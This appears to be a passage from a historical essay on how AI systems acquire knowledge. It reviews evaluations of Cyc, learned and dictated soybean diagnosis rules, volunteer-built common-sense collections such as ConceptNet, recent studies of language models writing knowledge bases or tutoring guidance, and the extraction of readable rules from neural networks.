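Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, was one of the few independent experts to question Cyc directly. He visited in 1994 with a prepared list of questions. According to a mailing-list post summarizing his report, the session barely got into the list, and Cyc's coverage seemed less than a third of what Lenat's accounts had led Pratt to expect. The post's writer doubted that a knowledge base three times larger would have made a real difference. Pratt told Stanford Magazine that Cyc's knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed for them.

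Pratt's session was short and produced no score, so it is evidence of a gap between Cyc and its publicity, but only rough evidence of how much Cyc could answer. Its strength is that Pratt chose the questions. Cyc did better on demonstrations that its staff chose. In one from the same year, a user typed "an adventurous man" and Cyc found a picture of a rock climber. A staff member had described the pictures in CycL beforehand, and Cyc had to use its general knowledge to connect climbing with adventure. Lenat wanted common sense for exactly this kind of task, but a handful of pictures can't show how often it would work.

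### How much old knowledge helps with a new task

Cycorp took part in High Performance Knowledge Bases, a program run from 1997 to 1999 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. Among other tasks, teams built systems to answer questions about an international crisis. In a 1999 paper, Paul Cohen and colleagues used the program's first year to examine whether prior knowledge makes such systems easier to build.

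Cohen and colleagues measured how much existing knowledge supports a new assertion. If the assertion uses n terms and k of them are already in the knowledge base, the support is k/n. For a made-up rule that a country which moves troops to a border alarms its neighbor, the support is 4/6, or about 67 percent, if "country", "moving", "border" and "neighbor" already have entries and "troops" and "alarm" do not. They found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others, and that several factors affected how much of it people used.

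This is a sensible but limited test of one of Lenat's main claims, that each new system would cost less because it could build on Cyc. An existing term saves the work of naming and classifying something, but the knowledge base may still lack the rules needed to reason about it. Someone also has to find the term, and will add a duplicate if they don't.

### Project Halo

In 2003 Vulcan, a company belonging to the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, compared three systems in the pilot phase of Project Halo. Allen wanted a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could tutor students in science and help researchers. Teams from Cycorp, SRI International (a research institute in California) and the German company Ontoprise each encoded the same 70 pages of material from the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, a college-level course that American students can take in high school. The systems then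 answered questions that the teams had not seen, and graders assessed both the answers and the written justifications.

Noah Friedland and colleagues reported in 2004 that all three systems did about as well as the median human candidate. A newspaper report put Cycorp's funding for the work at $0.7 million, which is $10,000 a page. At that rate a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million.

The result is some evidence for hand-written knowledge, since people turned a chapter into rules that answered new questions and justified the answers, much as PUFF's engineers had done for breathing tests. But it is weak support for Cyc in particular, because the other two teams did comparably well without starting from anything like Cyc's store of common sense. Chemistry problems of this type need few facts about everyday life, so having collected such facts gave no team an advantage. Testing the breadth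 that Lenat wanted would have required questions that went beyond the chapter.

### What customers used it for

Cycorp received its first large government contract in 1996. Lenat said in 2005 that the company had since earned about half its revenue from American government agencies and the rest from companies, mostly by building systems that let a user search several databases with one query. Detailed descriptions exist for only two of its applications.

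The first is the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008. It had more than 200,000 assertions about some 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. Analysts typed in a question, and Cyc offered fragments of CycL that might express parts of it. The analysts picked the right fragments, and Cyc combined them into a query and printed the answer with its chain of reasoning. Cyc's general knowledge did not always keep its counterterrorism work sensible. A magazine reported in 2003 that Cyc, developing scenarios for an attack on Hoover Dam, had suggested a thousand trained dolphins carrying explosives, although the dam is on a river in the desert.

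The second application, at the Cleveland Clinic, used a similar method to help researchers find patients for studies of heart surgery. Lenat and several co-authors described it in 2010. MIT Technology Review gives an example of a request: "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window." A pericardial window is an operation that drains fluid from the sac around the heart. In plain words, the request has to become something like this:

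```
p is a patient
w is a pericardial window operation
w was performed on p
b is a finding of bacteria
b came from p
b is later than w
```

The third and fifth lines are not in the typed request. A reader assumes that the bacteria were found in the patient who had the operation, and a program without this assumption would return useless matches. General knowledge is useful for supplying constraints like these, because they come from facts about patients, operations and time that apply in any hospital. Once the user had confirmed the fragments, Cyc combined them and ran the query on the clinic's records.

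Lenat said in 2019 that the Cleveland project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5 percent of the knowledge base, and that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were already there. This is the best figure in favor of reuse, but it comes from the developer and is a different measure from the one Cohen and colleagues used. A general statement, such as that a person who has an operation is alive at the time, may be used in thousands of answers, so it can make up much of the total without saving much work. The developers did not report what the same service would have cost without Cyc, which would show what the general knowledge was worth. Users also typed their requests in a restricted style and chose among the program's interpretations, so the system did not have to understand free English.

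Lenat and Marcus describe another project with the clinic, for the National Library of Medicine. Databases of patients' genomes show many statistical links between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Cyc looked for a causal chain that could explain each link. In their example, a mutation lies next to a gene, the gene makes a protein, and the protein sets off a reaction that ten steps later interferes with the renewal of bone, so the patient develops osteoporosis early. Such a chain usually predicts something else that researchers can check, here a slightly raised level of vitamin D. This is a good use of explicit reasoning, because a wrong explanation is likely to make a wrong prediction. Lenat and Marcus don't say how many chains Cyc proposed or how many of the predictions were true.

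### OpenCyc and ResearchCyc

Outsiders could have settled some of these questions if they had been able to use the system. In 2002 Cycorp released OpenCyc, which was free to anyone and began with 6,000 terms and 60,000 facts. ResearchCyc, for academic use, followed a few years later with more of the rules and a large English dictionary.

In 2010 Jordi Conesa and two colleagues published a study of ResearchCyc's usability. Its microtheories are supposed to form a hierarchy, so that a writer can put an assertion at the right level of generality. Conesa's group found that every microtheory was listed directly under the most general one, even when it also belonged several levels further down. Clothing, for example, appeared both directly under the top and beneath the microtheory for manufactured objects. Newcomers therefore could not tell from the listing where anything belonged, and choosing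 the right microtheory could take a trained specialist several minutes. If Cyc's staff had the same difficulty with each assertion, placing it would have taken most of the 8-minute average.

A second obstacle is that an apparent mistake may be a deliberate default, as with many of MYCIN's conditions, and the people who could tell the difference worked at Cycorp. Stephen Wolfram, whose company built the question-answering service Wolfram Alpha, had known Lenat for decades. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it.

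The last release of OpenCyc was in 2012. Cycorp withdrew it in 2017, explaining that separate versions had diverged and that people were mistaking OpenCyc, a fragment of Cyc, for Cyc itself. ResearchCyc ended around 2019. Between 2014 and 2016 the company also took most of its tutorials and reference documents off the web.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who studies common sense reasoning, and Gary Marcus reviewed the evidence on Cyc in 2015. They were sympathetic to hand-written knowledge, but found that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained, what it could do and where it failed. Some organizations had evaluated it privately. Outsiders could not tell how much of it dealt with common sense and how much with special fields such as medical records, and few examples of its everyday reasoning had been published. Davis wrote in 2016 that most AI researchers regarded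 Cyc as an elaborate failure. He suggested that Cycorp could change their minds by choosing any task it liked and publicly doing it well.

### The case for a readable chain of reasoning

Marcus, who had made this complaint with Davis, joined Lenat eight years later to argue for what Cyc could offer. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, starting with explanation. Someone who keeps asking why should get more and more basic reasons, each with a source, until the answers reach facts that need no justification.

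Their example starts with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc can reach the answer from six general assertions, which fit together like this:

```
a daughter is one of a person's children
people love their children
  -> this person loves this child
a first step is a significant accomplishment
people who see an event know who did what
  -> this person knows that someone they love
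     has accomplished something
knowing this makes people happy
happiness makes people smile
  -> this person is smiling
```

(The program itself works the other way around. It assumes that the person is not smiling and derives a contradiction.)

A reader can check this argument without special training, because everyone has an opinion on whether people love their children. This is an advantage over MYCIN, whose trace only someone with medical knowledge could read closely. The argument also goes deeper than MYCIN's rules did, because it consists of the reasons that Clancey found missing from them.

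A readable argument can still be wrong, because each assertion is only usually true. Lenat and Marcus note that errors become likely in a long chain. If six independent assertions each hold 95 percent of the time, all six hold in about 74 percent of cases. Lenat and Marcus also say that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step is independent and 99 percent reliable, all hundred hold in 37 percent of cases. The real figure may be much better, because many steps are matters of definition, like the first one above. But a reader who finds all hundred steps plausible still has less reason to trust the conclusion than they may feel they have.

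When generalizations conflict, Cyc collects the arguments on both sides. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc gives priority to the argument based on the more specific fact and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. The user also sees the losing argument and can dispute the choice.

Lenat and Marcus also defend Cyc's expressive logic as worth keeping, even though reasoning in it is slow. Cyc long had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but the staff switched it off after noticing that more than a million queries in a row, over decades, had called on it and run out of time. Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning modules, up from 20 in 1989.

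Cycorp wrote many of these modules after Cyc got the right answers on a new task but took too long. The staff showed Cyc's reasoning to people who could do the task quickly and asked them how they avoided the long route. For a chemistry application, the answer was a special notation that made equations easy to balance, and the staff wrote a module to use it. This was again elicitation, of the harder type that asks experts to describe how they think. Lenat had hoped that general knowledge would make systems for new fields cheap to build, but for some tasks Cyc needed its own round of interviews before it was usable.

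Lenat makes a more convincing case in his retrospective that imperfect design choices need not be fatal. In 1986 he had seen a Japanese project that first classified things by whether they had souls. Large trees did and small trees did not, so the team had to state twice that trees need water and sunlight, where a better scheme would have needed only one statement. Lenat concluded that a poor classification makes a knowledge base longer but not useless. This answers the objection that Cyc had to wait for philosophers to settle the right categories, provided the writers notice when a fact must be entered twice.

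### Cyc and language models

Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, and proposed joining it to a language model. The model would draft translations of English into CycL, and Cyc would repair them and test them against its existing knowledge. Cyc could also check the model's output and supply reasons for the statements it could prove.

As a trial, Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to translate into formal logic a question asking "you" about touching something blue in Paris on a particular day in 2022. The result impressed Cyc's staff until they read it closely. It had no term for "you", several predicates were wrong, and it said that the date touched the object. Lenat and Marcus thought it might still be a better starting point than the English sentence. They report no further trials, and GPT-3 is a poor guide to what models can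 do in 2026.

Liu finds a contradiction here. Lenat held for decades that turning English into logic requires common sense, and that a network trained from scratch cannot have any. If a language model can do the translation, one of those claims must be wrong. This is a strong objection to Lenat's older position but a weaker one to the proposal, which only needs the model to produce a draft, even a flawed one, that Cyc can correct. A single sentence isn't enough to show how much correction the drafts need.

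Most of Liu's other claims hold up against Lenat's own statements, including the missed forecasts and the 2023 admission that language understanding was still not good enough. Liu's claim that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks is true of the standard language tests. Lenat often cited sentences with ambiguous pronouns as a proof of real understanding, but Cycorp published no score on the collection of such sentences that researchers use. However, DARPA's program and Project Halo were outside tests with outside graders, though they measured other things. Liu also quotes anonymous former employees, who say that programmers often wrote custom procedures to produce answers that Lenat believed Cyc had derived from general principles. Nobody can verify this, though it fits the growth in special-purpose modules.

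### The idea and the company

Cycorp's secrecy explains some of Cyc's poor record. Researchers could not build on a system whose documentation kept disappearing, and nobody outside the company could check its coverage. A more open project might have found its errors sooner and attracted more users. It might also have published an evaluation, and a good result would have answered Davis and Marcus.

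Cycorp's staff had full access to Cyc and every reason to make it work, so secrecy doesn't explain why it never learned to read. Liu describes a similar case, which suggests that the problem was not specific to Cycorp. Starting in the 1990s, the software company ABBYY spent more than $80 million on a translation system that would convert each sentence into a universal representation of its meaning and then into another language. By the early 2010s it had concluded that it could not compete with Google's statistical translation, and it used the knowledge it had collected for other purposes. Cycorp and ABBYY had separate designs, but both spent decades on a formal language for meaning and got stuck at a similar point, on ordinary text.

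Part of the cost also came from the approach itself. Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total output usually fell, because the work lost coherence and had to pass through more layers of management. People writing a single knowledge base have to agree on its terms, so a larger team has more to agree on. Fifty people working for forty years may have been close to the fastest this approach could go with paid specialists in one organization.

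Since Lenat's death Cycorp has said little in public. Liu wrote to ask the company who led it, how large the knowledge base was and whether anyone had run it on standard tests, but received no reply. In 2025 Cycorp was still selling Cyc on its website as an alternative to machine learning. Its argument had changed little since its *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), which says that machine learning needs large amounts of data and cannot explain its results.

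Cyc began with the claim that general knowledge would cure the brittleness of expert systems, and that claim remains almost untested. Researchers could test it by giving an expert system the same cases with and without Cyc, mixing ordinary cases with ones from outside its field, like the rusty car. The difference in the number of absurd answers would measure what common sense added. Lenat and Marcus report no such comparison, and Davis and Marcus had found no systematic evaluation of Cyc at all.

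## Getting the knowledge without dictation: learned rules, volunteers and language models, 1979–2026

Researchers outside the Cyc project tried to get knowledge into programs without anyone dictating it. In the 1970s and 1980s they wrote programs that learned rules from cases experts had already decided. Around 2000 they began collecting common sense from volunteers on the web, and more recently they have asked language models to write the knowledge down. With these methods, writing down knowledge took less work, but someone still had to check whether it was right.

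### Soybean rules, dictated and learned

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and Richard Chilausky published the best-known comparison of dictated and learned rules, which dealt with soybean diseases. Three years later Michalski, Davis and colleagues described PLANT/ds, an expert system that contained both sets of rules, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*.

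PLANT/ds asked a grower about the plant and its surroundings, including the month, the rainfall and the color of any sores on the stem. The team chose the 41 features the program could ask about and distinguished two values of a feature only if the difference might change the diagnosis.

For the dictated rules, plant pathologists described how they recognize each disease. The team sorted each description into significant conditions, worth 80 percent of the score, and confirmatory ones, worth 20 percent, and averaged the conditions within each group. This is the rule for powdery mildew, applied to two plants that differ only in where the mildew is growing:

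| Condition | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Significant: it is August or September | 1 | 1 |
| Significant: the leaves are abnormal | 1 | 1 |
| Significant: mildew on the upper leaf surface | 1 | 0 |
| Confirmatory: rainfall is below normal | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmatory: temperature is normal or above | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = **0.90** | 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.5 = **0.63** |

PLANT/ds ignored any disease that scored below 0.65, so it would not suggest powdery mildew for plant B. It also listed every disease within 0.2 of the best score. For plant A that included downy mildew, at about 0.79.

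For the learned rules, the team gave a program a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed. The archived version of the data, the *Large Soybean Database* (1988), has 290 cases for learning and 340 for testing. In outline, the program builds the rule for a disease like this:

1. It takes one case of the disease.
2. It looks for a general combination of conditions that fits this case but fits no case of any other disease.
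3. It sets aside every case of the disease that the combination covers.
4. It repeats these steps with one of the remaining cases until none are left.

The finished rule lists combinations, any one of which is enough for the diagnosis. The two sets of rules performed as follows on 340 test cases.

| | Dictated rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease anywhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
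| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The dictated rules nearly always included the right disease in a list of about three, so they were mainly worse at ranking. The team, rather than the pathologists, may be responsible for some of that. It used the same 80 and 20 percent weights for every disease and usually weighted the conditions within a group equally, although a pathologist might consider one symptom nearly decisive. The learned rules also had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the test cases, so they could pick up local habits in how people recorded the plants.

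In 1990 and 1991 Marion Edwards, a researcher in England, tried to reproduce the result from the archived data. She could not match the published figures for the dictated rules, even for a simple rule. Bloedorn forwarded her notes to the archive in *Soybean data explanation* (1992). In 144 cases the data described a plant's stem as normal but also fallen over, and Edwards concluded that somebody had probably swapped two codes.

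She also found that the two rules for Phyllosticta leaf spot, a fungal disease, contradict each other. The dictated rule requires normal or heavy rain, and the learned rule requires normal or light rain. The archived cases had normal or light rain, but another set of Michalski's data had normal or heavy rain. Edwards could not tell which was correct, and comparing accuracy did not help. The program identified 50 percent of the cases of this disease whether she changed the rule to match the data or the data to match the rule.

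### Michie's hope, and rules nobody could read

Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, took the soybean work as evidence that experts can make good decisions and supply good examples without being able to state good rules. He called such experts "subarticulate". Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, cite an earlier version of the experiment, from 1976, in which the expert's own rules diagnosed 83 percent of the test cases correctly and the learned rules over 99 percent.

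Michie hoped that programs could make up for this. In a 1986 paper he used the word "superarticulacy" for a program's ability to state a skill more fully than the people who have it can. An expert could then read the learned rules, recognize them as an account of his own skill, and teach from them. The rules had to be both accurate and readable, but learned rules were often accurate without being readable.

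In 1979 Ross Quinlan described ID3, a program he had written after Donald Michie challenged him to find rules for a chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight. ID3 learns a decision tree, a branching series of questions, by choosing at each point the question that best separates the remaining cases. Its trees classified the positions correctly, but chess players could make little sense of the larger ones.

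The soybean rules are easier to read than that, but they have a similar fault. A person would describe purple seed stain as a disease that appears in September or October and leaves the seeds abnormal and purple. The learned rule, somewhat shortened, was this:

```
IF    the plant's height is normal, and
      the damage is minor, and
      the leaf spots have no yellow halos, and
      the seeds are abnormal and discolored,
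      but normal in size
OR    the leaves are normal, and
      the seeds are abnormal, but normal in size
THEN  the disease is purple seed stain
```

The second half doesn't mention color, and presumably worked because few other diseases in the data damaged the seeds but not the leaves. A grower whose crop had a new disease that did the same would get a confident wrong answer. Someone who wanted to learn what purple seed stain looks like would also do better to ask a pathologist.

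In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, Bloomfield tried Expert-Ease, a commercial descendant of ID3, on a problem with an obvious answer. He gave it ten points on a grid and marked which lay on the line Y = X. The program could only test whether X or Y was above some number, so it cut the grid into rectangles labeled yes or no. A new point would get the label of the rectangle it fell in, whether or not it was on the line. Bloomfield also reports that adding one example could produce a substantially different tree, which tested features the old one had ignored. An expert who had learned to recognize his own skill in the old tree would have to do the same with the new one.

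Bratko and Michie answered that no rule, learned or dictated, can be better than the vocabulary it is written in. If someone adds the feature "X equals Y", the program finds the short rule at once. This answers the example well, but a person has to think of the feature first. Bratko and Michie had found that learning programs helped experts notice missing features, but they did not mention that an expert who thinks of "X equals Y" has already found the rule.

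Bloomfield also doubted that experts who cannot state their rules could choose a good set of examples. Bratko and Michie had better evidence on this point, because the examples had been good enough in the soybean work and in their own industrial and medical projects. Michie was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease, as the article discloses.

Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, found a partial remedy. He had a chess expert divide a difficult endgame into smaller, named questions, and used a learning program to produce a small tree for each. People could follow the result because each tree answered a question that a chess player might ask. The program learned how to answer the questions, but the expert still had to supply the divisions and the names, which are much of what Clancey had called structure when he found it missing from MYCIN.

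### Sentences from volunteers

Learning from decided cases requires records of those cases, which mostly don't exist for common sense, because nobody writes down a decision that a hammer is for driving nails. In 2000, Push Singh and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab opened a website called Open Mind Common Sense, where any member of the public could add a sentence. The site gave contributors prompts, such as a short story to explain or an unfinished sentence about what something is used for.

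In about two years, some 9,000 people entered roughly 450,000 items. Cyc had 1.5 million assertions by then, after 600 person-years. The volunteers cost almost nothing and needed no training in logic, but the judges Singh's group used rated only about three quarters of a sample as largely true. Some of the rest were jokes, nonsense or personal opinions.

The sentences were in English, so a program could not reason with them directly. Hugo Liu and Singh therefore built ConceptNet, which they described in 2004. They used patterns to turn sentences into links between short phrases, with about twenty types of link:

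```
A hammer is for driving nails    ->  UsedFor(hammer, drive nail)
People eat when they are hungry  ->  MotivatedByGoal(eat, hungry)
```

This is much less than CycL can express. A link has no conditions or exceptions, and nothing to show whether it holds always or only sometimes. A phrase such as "bank" can have two meanings. ConceptNet therefore could not support a chain of deductions like Cyc's argument about the smiling parent. It was useful for looser tasks, such as finding words related to a topic, and people could download it and use it the same day. Later versions added material from dictionaries and other collections, including OpenCyc, and by 2017 ConceptNet had about 21 million links in many languages.

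A collection like this still has gaps, and a program that looks up a phrase nobody entered finds nothing. In 2019 Antoine Bosselut and colleagues used the collections as training data instead. They took a language model that OpenAI had trained on ordinary text and trained it further on links from ConceptNet and from ATOMIC, a collection of several hundred thousand statements that paid workers had written about everyday events. Given the beginning of a link, such as "a person forgets an umbrella" and the relation "as a result, the person", the resulting system, COMET, writes an ending. Human judges accepted up to 91.7 percent of its new ConceptNet-style links and up to 77.5 percent of its new ATOMIC-style links.

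COMET could complete phrases that were in neither collection, which suggests that much of its knowledge came from the language model's original training text and that it mainly learned the format from the collections. But while a developer can delete a false link from ConceptNet, COMET has no such entry, so its developers can only retrain it and hope the error goes away.

### What language models know without being told

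By 2019 language models had also come close to solving Lenat's favorite test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Hector Levesque had turned sentences like the one about police and demonstrators into a formal challenge in 2011, and several models, after extra training on similar sentences, were answering more than 90 percent correctly. In 2023 GPT-4 scored about 95 percent, roughly what people score, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

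These tests have become too easy to separate good models, and published questions may have been in the models' training data. SimpleBench, which began in 2024, keeps most of its questions private. They look like school problems but depend on noticing something obvious. In one, a person keeps adding ice cubes to a hot frying pan, and a reader who only does the arithmetic misses that the ice melts. A small group of people without special training averaged about 84 percent. The best models scored about 42 percent in the fall of 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 76 percent in November 2025. Several newer models have come out since, so the gap is probably smaller now.

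SimpleBench exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because its makers picked questions that models tend to get wrong. Its questions are also multiple-choice, and a model that chooses the right answer may still make foolish mistakes halfway through a long task. Even so, the improvement is large. But nobody can list the knowledge in these models, so researchers have tried to get the models to write it out.

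### A model writes Prolog

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to fill the knowledge base of an expert system. They wrote it in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules and whose engine works backward from a question, as MYCIN mostly did. The user supplies a topic such as Plato. The program asks the language model for a set number of related concepts and the relations between them, writes the answers as Prolog lines, and then asks the same question about each new concept, down to a set depth. The output looks roughly like this:

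```
concept(theory_of_forms).
related_to(theory_of_forms, plato).
wrote(plato, the_republic).
```

Garrido-Merchán and Puente tested this on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy. Each topic produced about 300 lines, from which they drew ten at random, giving 250 lines per model. They or unnamed helpers compared these lines with encyclopedias and academic works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two errors (99.2 percent correct) and GPT-4.1 had one (99.6 percent correct). By the paper's own cautious formula, two errors in 250 lines support an accuracy of at least about 91 percent.

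The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the lines can hardly be wrong. The program automatically writes that each new item is a concept and is related to the item before it, and few checkers would reject a line such as "the theory of forms is related to Plato".

A second check used only claims that could be false, such as a person's date of birth or who wrote a book. Garrido-Merchán and Puente compared 76 of these, on four topics, with Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. Only 36 matched. Most of the others failed because the automatic search found the wrong entry, such as the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play, or because Wikidata had no information. Garrido-Merchán and Puente went through the 26 apparent contradictions by hand and concluded that 24 of the claims were true. In total, 60 of the 62 claims that the check could decide were correct,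 or 96.8 percent. Automatic checking saved less labor than it might seem, since a person had to look at a third of the claims.

They also loaded the files for 25 more topics into a Prolog engine and confirmed that the files ran, which shows that the syntax was correct. Nobody gave the systems a problem to solve or compared them with an expert, so they are arguably not expert systems in MYCIN's sense. The model wrote mostly reference knowledge that was already in books, whereas the knowledge acquisition bottleneck mainly concerned knowledge that was not in books, such as PUFF's rules.

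### A model describes what tutors do

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to capture that harder kind of knowledge. They used real conversations between math tutors and children in first to fifth grade, each ending with a mistake by the child. An earlier research team had collected the conversations, asked expert teachers to write the reply they would have given, and interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide on a reply. The interviews produced a framework with three steps: identify the error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

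Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations, with both novice and expert replies, to GPT-4o and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. It returned a list of steps, eight in the published example, which included beginning by acknowledging the student's effort and ending with encouragement.

GPT-4o then replied to 122 new mistakes with either the model's steps from the conversations, the experts' framework or no guidance. GPT-4o also graded each reply from 0 to 10 on how useful, caring and human it was. Compared with no guidance, the experts' framework raised the average score by 0.47 and the model's steps raised it by 0.72. The difference of about 0.25 between the two kinds of guidance is statistically significant, but it came mostly from the caring score. The difference in usefulness was 0.17, which was not statistically significant.

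In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience tutoring math wrote their own replies after reading one of the guides or no guide. The graders judged these replies only on usefulness and caring.

| Guidance | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote from conversations | −0.09 |

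According to the grading model, novices using the last guide did about as well as the experts. The guide again did better than the interview framework on caring, but the two did not differ significantly in usefulness. About 60 percent of the novices' replies began with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try".

These results support a narrower claim than the title. GPT-4o's steps were good instructions for getting a high score, and they took far less work than interviews. But nobody checked whether they describe how the expert teachers decide. One reason to doubt it is that, in the first experiment, replies that followed the steps scored 0.68 higher than the experts' own. Those replies probably contained more of something that raises the score, most likely praise.

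The experts may also be right to do less of it. A teacher who has been working with a child for half an hour might reasonably skip "Good try" and go straight to the error. Two general teaching guides from university websites, which contained nothing specific to the expert tutors, did about as well overall as GPT-4o's steps but scored lower on usefulness.

Cho and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grading against that of eight people with tutoring experience, who rated 40 of the replies. The two rankings agreed fairly well on caring (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). On usefulness, the quality that best separates good tutors from merely nice ones, the correlation was only 0.54. The main findings held with graders and models from two other companies. With an older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the experts' framework did better than anything the model extracted.

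The framework from the interviews is also an easy test of elicitation, because it lists ten possible strategies and ten possible intentions but leaves the tutor to choose among them. MYCIN's engineers would have worked through more cases until they had rules for making that choice.

### Two people and a recorder

In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) went back to interviews, this time to collect experts' reasoning as training data for language models. They argue that experts who write down their reasoning on their own leave out the steps they consider obvious. Their method records a conversation between an expert and a knowledge engineer, transcribes it, and cuts it into samples of reasoning, with 10 to 20 samples from each hour of talk. The samples are in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate them into rules.

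The engineer's most important question changes a condition that the expert relied on without mentioning. In an invented example, a novelist says that the detective must keep quiet until the last chapter because readers want to solve the case themselves. Asking what would change if readers had watched the murder in chapter one might reveal the novelist's assumption that the suspense comes from the killer's identity. Asking whether the detective could speak sooner if readers didn't want to solve the case would only repeat the reason the novelist gave.

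Zou and Xu tested the method on themselves. Xu, the expert on detective and mystery fiction, wrote 20 samples alone, and the two produced 20 more on the same topics by talking. Three language models then scored all 40 from 1 to 5, with no indication of which method had produced each one.

| Quality | Conversation | Expert alone | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural reasoning, with hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 | yes |
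| Information per sentence | 3.02 | 4.07 | yes, for writing alone |
| No missing steps | 2.91 | 2.63 | no |
| Hidden premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | no |
| Reasoning tested against changed conditions | 1.50 | 1.20 | no |

The large difference in the top row follows almost by definition, since people hesitate and correct themselves when they talk and edit this out when they write. Only the rows about missing steps and hidden premises bear on the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and there the conversation did not do reliably better. Zou and Xu suggest that properly trained engineers would do better, but they have not tested this.

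No person rated the samples, and the paper's statistic for how well the three models agreed is close to zero for most of the qualities. For natural reasoning it is −0.06, where 1 means perfect agreement. Zou and Xu attribute this to the lack of variation within each group of samples, which would explain the figure only if they calculated it for each group separately. Over all 40 samples, judges who gave one group nearly 5 and the other nearly 1 would agree almost perfectly, so either the figure or the explanation is probably wrong.

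### From writing to checking

Language models have made writing facts almost free. Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that with 30 concepts per question and a depth of three, GPT-4.1 would write about 750,000 facts in 30 hours for $325. At Cyc's average of 8 minutes per assertion, writing that many would have taken 50 person-years.

Someone then has to check the facts. At one minute each, 750,000 facts take 12,500 hours, or more than six person-years. If 0.4 percent of them are wrong, as in the sample of lines from GPT-4.1, the knowledge base contains about 3,000 errors. Checking a random sample of 250 lines takes much less time, but it only estimates the number of errors and leaves nearly all of them in place. That hardly matters for a quiz about Plato, but a hospital would want to find the errors.

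A program can also do part of the checking. In 2021 Peter West and colleagues had GPT-3 write about 6.5 million commonsense statements in the style of ATOMIC. Human judges accepted about 73 percent of a sample, a lower share than for statements written by paid workers. The researchers then trained a second, smaller model on about 10,000 human judgments and used it to discard doubtful statements. When it discarded more than half of the statements, judges accepted about 96 percent of the rest. People therefore made about 10,000 judgments instead of writing millions of sentences. The judgments required no special knowledge, because anyone can tell whether a person who forgets an umbrella may get wet.

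Rules that record expert judgment are harder to check this way, because few people can judge them and they are not in any reference work. Experts may find it easier to recognize a bad rule than to state a good one, and TEIRESIAS relied on this when it showed them MYCIN's reasoning. But Bloomfield warned that a rule can look reasonable to an expert without being valid or being the one the expert actually uses. Both rainfall conditions for Phyllosticta leaf spot would look reasonable to most readers. A pathologist could say which one he believes, but somebody would have to examine infected soybeans in wet and dry years to find out which is right.

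## Writing a learned judgment out as rules a person can check, 1995–2026

A trained model is in one way easier for a knowledge engineer to study than a human expert. Its explanations of its judgments may be wrong, but it can judge as many real or invented cases as it is given. Since the 1990s, researchers have used these judgments to fit readable rules to models that people cannot interpret directly. More recently, they have tried to fit such rules to the human choices from which language models learn what counts as a good answer.

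### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a written set of rules reproduces the judgments it describes. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the rules give the same verdict as the judge.

Fidelity, how often the rules agree with the model, is different from accuracy, how often they are right. Suppose a model is right in 90 percent of yes-or-no cases, and a set of rules agrees with it in 85 percent. The rules could then be right in anything from 75 to 95 percent of cases. They reach 95 if all the model's mistakes fall among the cases where the rules disagree with it, and 75 if none do. Someone who only wants good decisions should prefer the more accurate rules, but someone who wants to know what the model will do needs rules that share its mistakes.

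A rule can have high fidelity to a model and still explain little about its decisions. If a model approves 90 percent of loan applications, the rule "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 90 percent, but it doesn't explain why any applicant was rejected.

In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik described TREPAN, an early program for fitting readable rules to a neural network. It built a decision tree that imitated the network. Quinlan's ID3 could learn only from the cases it was given, so it had few to work with toward the ends of the branches. TREPAN could generate more cases for a branch and label them with the network's output. To decide which branch to extend next, it multiplied the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 20 percent of cases reach, with 10 percent disagreement, scores 0.02, so it is extended before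 a branch that 2 percent reach, with 50 percent disagreement, which scores 0.01. TREPAN therefore worked on the most common disagreements first, and the user could stop it while the tree was still small enough to read.

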